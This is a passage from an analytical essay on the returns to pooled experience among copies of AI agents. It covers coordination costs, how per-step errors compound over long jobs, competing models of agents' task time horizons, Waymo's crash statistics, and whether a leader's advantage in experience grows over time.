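Agents that work for different people have additional problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents acting for simulated users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, exchanging clear requests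 and responses, but have trouble when they must work together as long-term peers.

### The bill for sharing lessons alone

A robot can upload its records and download a better model without any information about the other robots. A group of such robots can't avoid the costs in the upper part of this table, but it incurs those in the lower part only when copies work on something together.

| Cost | When it arises | Each copy's share after the collective doubles |
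|---|---|---|
| Uploading records | Sharing lessons | Unchanged |
| Training a model of fixed size | Sharing lessons | Unchanged |
| Training a model that grows with the data | Sharing lessons | Doubles |
| Testing, with β = 0.28 | Sharing lessons | Falls by 39% |
| Installing one update a day | Sharing lessons | Unchanged |
| Reporting up a tree | Joint work | Rises a little, toward a limit |
| Exchanging messages with everyone | Joint work | Roughly doubles |

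When overhead takes the same share of working time before and after a doubling, it cancels out of the break-even rule, and any γ above zero makes the doubling worthwhile in terms of working time. The main risk is then that training costs too much, especially if the model has to grow along with the data.

Robots that share lessons can need to communicate during the working day, for example so that 10,000 of them don't all send in records of the same new box. If every robot told every other robot what it had found, that would take almost 100 million messages. The central computer can instead count the records as they arrive and, after the tenth, tell each robot to stop, which takes 10,000 messages.

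## How a small fall in error turns into useful work

The amount of overhead that a doubling can justify depends on γ, the exponent relating a copy's useful output to the number of copies it learns with. The simplest examples set γ equal to β, so 6.4% fewer errors meant 6.8% more output. On long jobs the gain could be much larger, because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

### Long jobs and small errors

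Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make this argument for language models. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p = 1 − ε, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the job. Its chance of completing n steps is p^n, so the longest job it completes with probability s has a length of

H = ln s / ln p ≈ −ln s / ε

At 98% accuracy per step, the agent finishes a 34-step job half the time. At 99%, it finishes a 69-step job half the time, and at 99.5%, a 138-step job. Each improvement doubles the length of job the agent can finish at that rate, even though the gains look small and shrinking on a test of single steps.

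The team tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. It was then given words from the list and had to add their numbers to a running total. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models kept the total correct for much longer than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones were also almost perfect on a single step.

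Models that reason in writing before they answer did far better. The largest number of words that GPT-5 could add up in one go with at least 80% success was 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be 99.990% and Claude's 99.948%. That gap of 0.04 percentage points is a fivefold difference in errors, one in about 9,800 steps compared with one in about 1,900, and it corresponds to a fivefold difference in the number of words each model could add up.

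### What a doubling of experience adds

If the error rate per step, ε, falls as D^(−β), where D is the pooled experience, the length of the longest job, H, grows only as D^β. With β = 0.095, doubling the experience lengthens the longest job by 6.8%, and doubling the job's length takes about 1,475 times as much experience. As Sinha and colleagues point out, job length can keep doubling at regular intervals while accuracy per step seems to level off. This requires the error rate to halve at regular intervals, so returns to pooled experience still diminish.

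A job's value may rise faster than its length. In Tremlett and Ord's discussion thread, the commenter Ben West thought it too simple to assume a constant hourly wage, which would make a job twice as long worth twice as much. An agent that can work a whole shift unattended may well be worth more than twice as much as one that needs help halfway through.

For a job of fixed length n, the chance of success is about e^(−nε), where nε is the average number of errors the agent would make over the whole job. One doubling of experience then has these effects:

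| Average errors per job, nε | Success before | Success after, β = 0.095 | Relative gain, β = 0.095 | Relative gain, β = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.93% | 38% | 142% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 21% | 70% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 39.2% | 6.6% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 91.1% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Differentiating the formula gives γ = β·nε. So γ exceeds β only when nε is above 1, meaning the agent would average more than one error per job and fail at least 63% of the time. At nε = 5, a doubling is worthwhile even if the added coordination takes up to 27% of each copy's productive time, but at nε = 0.1 the limit is only about 0.6%.

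The 38% gain is less impressive in practice, because the agent still fails more than 99 times in 100. It is valuable when a failed attempt wastes little and is easy to recognize. In a search for a proof that a computer can check, for example, the agent needs 27% fewer attempts per proof. The gain in percentage points is largest at nε = 1.

Checking the work along the way removes most of the compounding. In a 500-step job with a 1% error rate per step (nε = 5), an agent that starts over after every failed attempt needs about 75,000 steps on average to finish. If a perfect check after every ten steps takes one extra step, and the agent redoes the last ten whenever the check finds an error, the job takes about 608 steps. Doubling the experience lowers this to about 604, a gain of 0.6%, compared with 38% without the checks. Small improvements in accuracy therefore matter most in jobs where nobody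 can check the intermediate steps.

### From loss to errors per step

These figures assume that errors per step fall along the same curve as the reducible loss. The two are directly connected if a job has only one correct answer, T tokens long, because the chance of producing it is then about e^(−LT), where L is the reducible loss per token. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation, and *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) builds a similar model of long tasks.

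In most jobs, many different wordings are acceptable, so a fall in loss needn't bring an equal fall in mistakes that matter. If only one wording were acceptable, Chinchilla's reducible loss from limited data, 0.163, would give it about one chance in 12 million of getting a 100-token answer right, and real models do much better than that.

Mistakes may fall faster than loss. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Within two families of models, the horizon grew as about the 0.454th power of training compute, so doubling the compute lengthened it by 37%. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from the DeepMind law that halving errors takes about 90 times as much compute. At that rate, doubling the compute would lengthen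 the horizon by only 11%.

However, the estimate is based on 30 data points, and the researchers inferred one model family's horizons from other benchmarks. The curve also showed signs of flattening. The Llama models differed in size but were trained on the same text, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of more experience.

Different kinds of step can also respond differently. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that inserting extra text harmed the model's ability to keep a counter up to date far more than it harmed the work on the current step. An agent could learn a great deal about individual steps and still lose track of how far it has got in the task.

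### Ord's half-life and its rivals

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-error formula to METR's tests. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that finishes a one-day job half the time therefore finishes a two-day job a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long.

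METR's own data fit this only roughly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, not three times. Hamilton (2026) therefore let the failure rate change during a task, with a success rate of

e^(−(t/λ)^k)

where t is the task's length and λ sets the scale. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a smaller k means that failures become less likely as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

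This persuaded Ord, who concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do better on very long tasks than his first model predicted, and worse on short ones. If an agent finishes ten-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of nearly nine minutes, but k = 0.6 implies it only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, so Ord calls these horizons deeply uncertain.

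Experience would be more valuable for long jobs if the failure rate fell as a job went on. If learning cuts the accumulated risk on every task by the same share, the horizon grows as D^(β/k). With β = 0.095 and k = 0.6, doubling D lengthens the horizon by 11.6%, compared with 6.8% when the failure rate is constant (k = 1).

But the apparent fall may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. If half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, the hard ones lower the success rate at short lengths, while at long lengths nearly all the successes are on easy ones. The average curve then flattens even if each task has a constant failure rate. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that no curve of the kind METR uses can rule it out.

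Zhao used repeated attempts at the same tasks to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. If failures become less likely as an attempt goes on, the chance of two one-hour successes instead equals the chance of completing a single task longer than two hours. If failures become more likely, the matching task is shorter than two hours.

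None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. These results rely on assumptions Zhao couldn't verify, including that attempts fail independently. A rising rate could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. If Zhao's typical estimates for leading models are right, a doubling lengthens the horizon by only about 3%.

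*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests instead that long tasks are hard because they are more likely to contain one very hard part. In this model, the odds of success equal the agent's strength divided by the task's length. If a doubling raises strength by 6.8%, it raises the success rate on any task by at most 6.8%. An agent that finishes a job 0.67% of the time would improve to 0.72%, not to the 0.93% that the constant-rate model predicts. The 38% gain therefore depends on a part of the curve where METR's data don't clearly favor either model. Ord replied that he saw the constant rate as a first approximation and expected a better model to replace it.

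Errors are also not independent. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models were no better at resisting this, but models that reasoned before answering did resist it. The effect doesn't matter when the first mistake ruins the job, but it makes recovery harder when the agent could have corrected the mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, but finds that long runs tend to either end well or derail completely.

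Recent models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for working 3D scenes. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and one setup of Claude Fable 5.1 scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's Codex tool, so better software around a model may help more than another doubling of its experience.

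### Miles between crashes

Almost every car trip ends safely, so counting completed trips hides most of the value of safer driving. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance, or 82% fewer. This implies about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 260,000 miles for people. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

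At Waymo's rate, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 290,000 chance of an injury crash. Cutting that risk by 6.4% raises the share of trips without an injury crash by about 0.00002%, which would justify almost no coordination. Over a billion miles, however, the same cut prevents about 44 of 685 injury crashes.

The benefit to the operator depends on how much crashes cost it. If crashes use up 10% of what the cars would otherwise earn, 6.4% fewer crashes raises profit by 0.7%. If they use up 90%, profit rises by 57%. A small improvement can matter even more when it brings a car up to a regulator's safety standard, because until then the car can't carry passengers and earns nothing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly said that fairly small improvements in AI in general may unlock valuable or risky capabilities.

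A limit far above the current level is harder to reach because, with the exponents measured for language models, even halving the crash rate takes many times as much experience.

The most serious crashes are too rare to show how quickly experience helps. Through March 2026, Waymo had driven about 221 million miles with 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. The reductions at 170 million miles (92%) and 270 million miles (95%) are also consistent with a total of about three crashes. Even if the cars' crash rate had not improved after 170 million miles, they would have had a 17% chance of driving the next 100 million without another serious-injury crash.

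Common crashes aren't frequent enough either. To reliably detect a 6.4% fall in injury crashes, a standard test would need about 3,600 of them, or over 5 billion miles of driving, with each version of the software. An operator would have to judge most updates by near misses and simulations instead.

### A rival with ten times the experience

With β = 0.095, a collective with ten times its rival's experience has about 20% less reducible loss. If its error rate is proportional to that loss and constant throughout a job, it can finish jobs 24% longer with the same chance of success. Whether this advantage is minor or decisive depends on how the two compete.

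In the Bradley–Terry model of contests, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths. Ord compares this to a raffle where each side puts tickets into a hat. If strength is one divided by the error rate, the leader has 1.24 tickets for every one of its rival's and wins 55% of the time.

Other contests leave less to luck. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model in which uncertainty, σ, can vary. As σ approaches zero, the side with the smallest advantage is certain to win. One way to write such a contest is to raise the ratio of strengths to the power 1/σ to get the odds:

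| What the two collectives do | Rival's success | Leader's success, β = 0.095 | Leader's success, β = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does a job that the rival usually finishes | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Each does a job on which the rival averages five errors | 0.7% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| They compete for one prize, σ = 1 | 45% or 34% | 55% | 66% |
| They compete for one prize, σ = 0.1 | 10% or 0.2% | 90% | 99.8% |

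A company whose robots finish 92% of jobs instead of 90% can probably charge a little more. But when two trading systems chase the same bargain, the slower one gets nothing. In an ordinary market, a small advantage could win every customer only if they all picked the best product, and the search experiments suggest that users hardly react to moderate differences in quality.

Loss may also understate the leader's strength. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that a game-playing agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, as if strength were proportional to compute. A tenfold advantage would then win 91% of games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength in the game of Hex on small boards grows as compute to the power of about 1.3, which would raise this to 95%. Both results are for compute in games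 with fixed rules. Pooled experience may do much less for a collective that faces people or changing markets.

### When a lead grows

Patel's prediction on the Dwarkesh Podcast that leads will compound depends on how strongly customers respond to better performance. Suppose a 1% advantage in performance attracts θ percent more new experience. If performance grows as D^β, each collective's experience grows at a rate of

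dD/dt = a·D^(βθ)

where a is the same for both. The ratio between the two collectives' experience widens only if βθ is above 1. With β = 0.095, θ has to exceed 10.5. A leader with ten times the experience performs 24% better, and this would have to bring in ten times as much new experience just to keep the ratio where it was. With β = 0.28, θ has to exceed 3.6. With an exponent near 1, as in the phone-packing experiment, anything more than a proportional response is enough.

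If new experience doesn't depend on performance at all, the lead shrinks in relative terms. Suppose the leader starts with ten units of experience and its rival with one, and both add one unit a month. After 90 months they have 100 and 91.

Patel also expects customers to become locked in, because replacing an AI that has learned a company's work would be like firing an experienced employee. Lock-in would help both the leader and its rival keep their customers, so new experience would depend less on who performs best, which lowers θ.

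A leader can also pull ahead by spending more. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns eventually leave even the fastest-growing developers with little advantage in capability. Fogelson and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, later found that this depends on how capability is measured. The gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the success rate on a fixed job, but the leader can keep or extend its advantage on a measure without one, such as the length of job an agent can finish.

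Suppose two collectives each finish the same job 37% of the time. One quadruples its experience every year and the other doubles it, with β = 0.28. The gap in their success rates is about 18 percentage points after five years, then narrows to 11 after ten and 2 after twenty. By then, the leader can finish jobs 49 times as long as its rival can. Customers who need only the original job have little reason to prefer the leader, but those with much longer jobs may have no alternative.

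However, the rival doesn't have to gather all the experience itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that competitors may catch up by stealing a leader's model, if they have the skill to use and improve it. A rival that stole a collective's model would get much of what millions of copies had learned without paying to run them.
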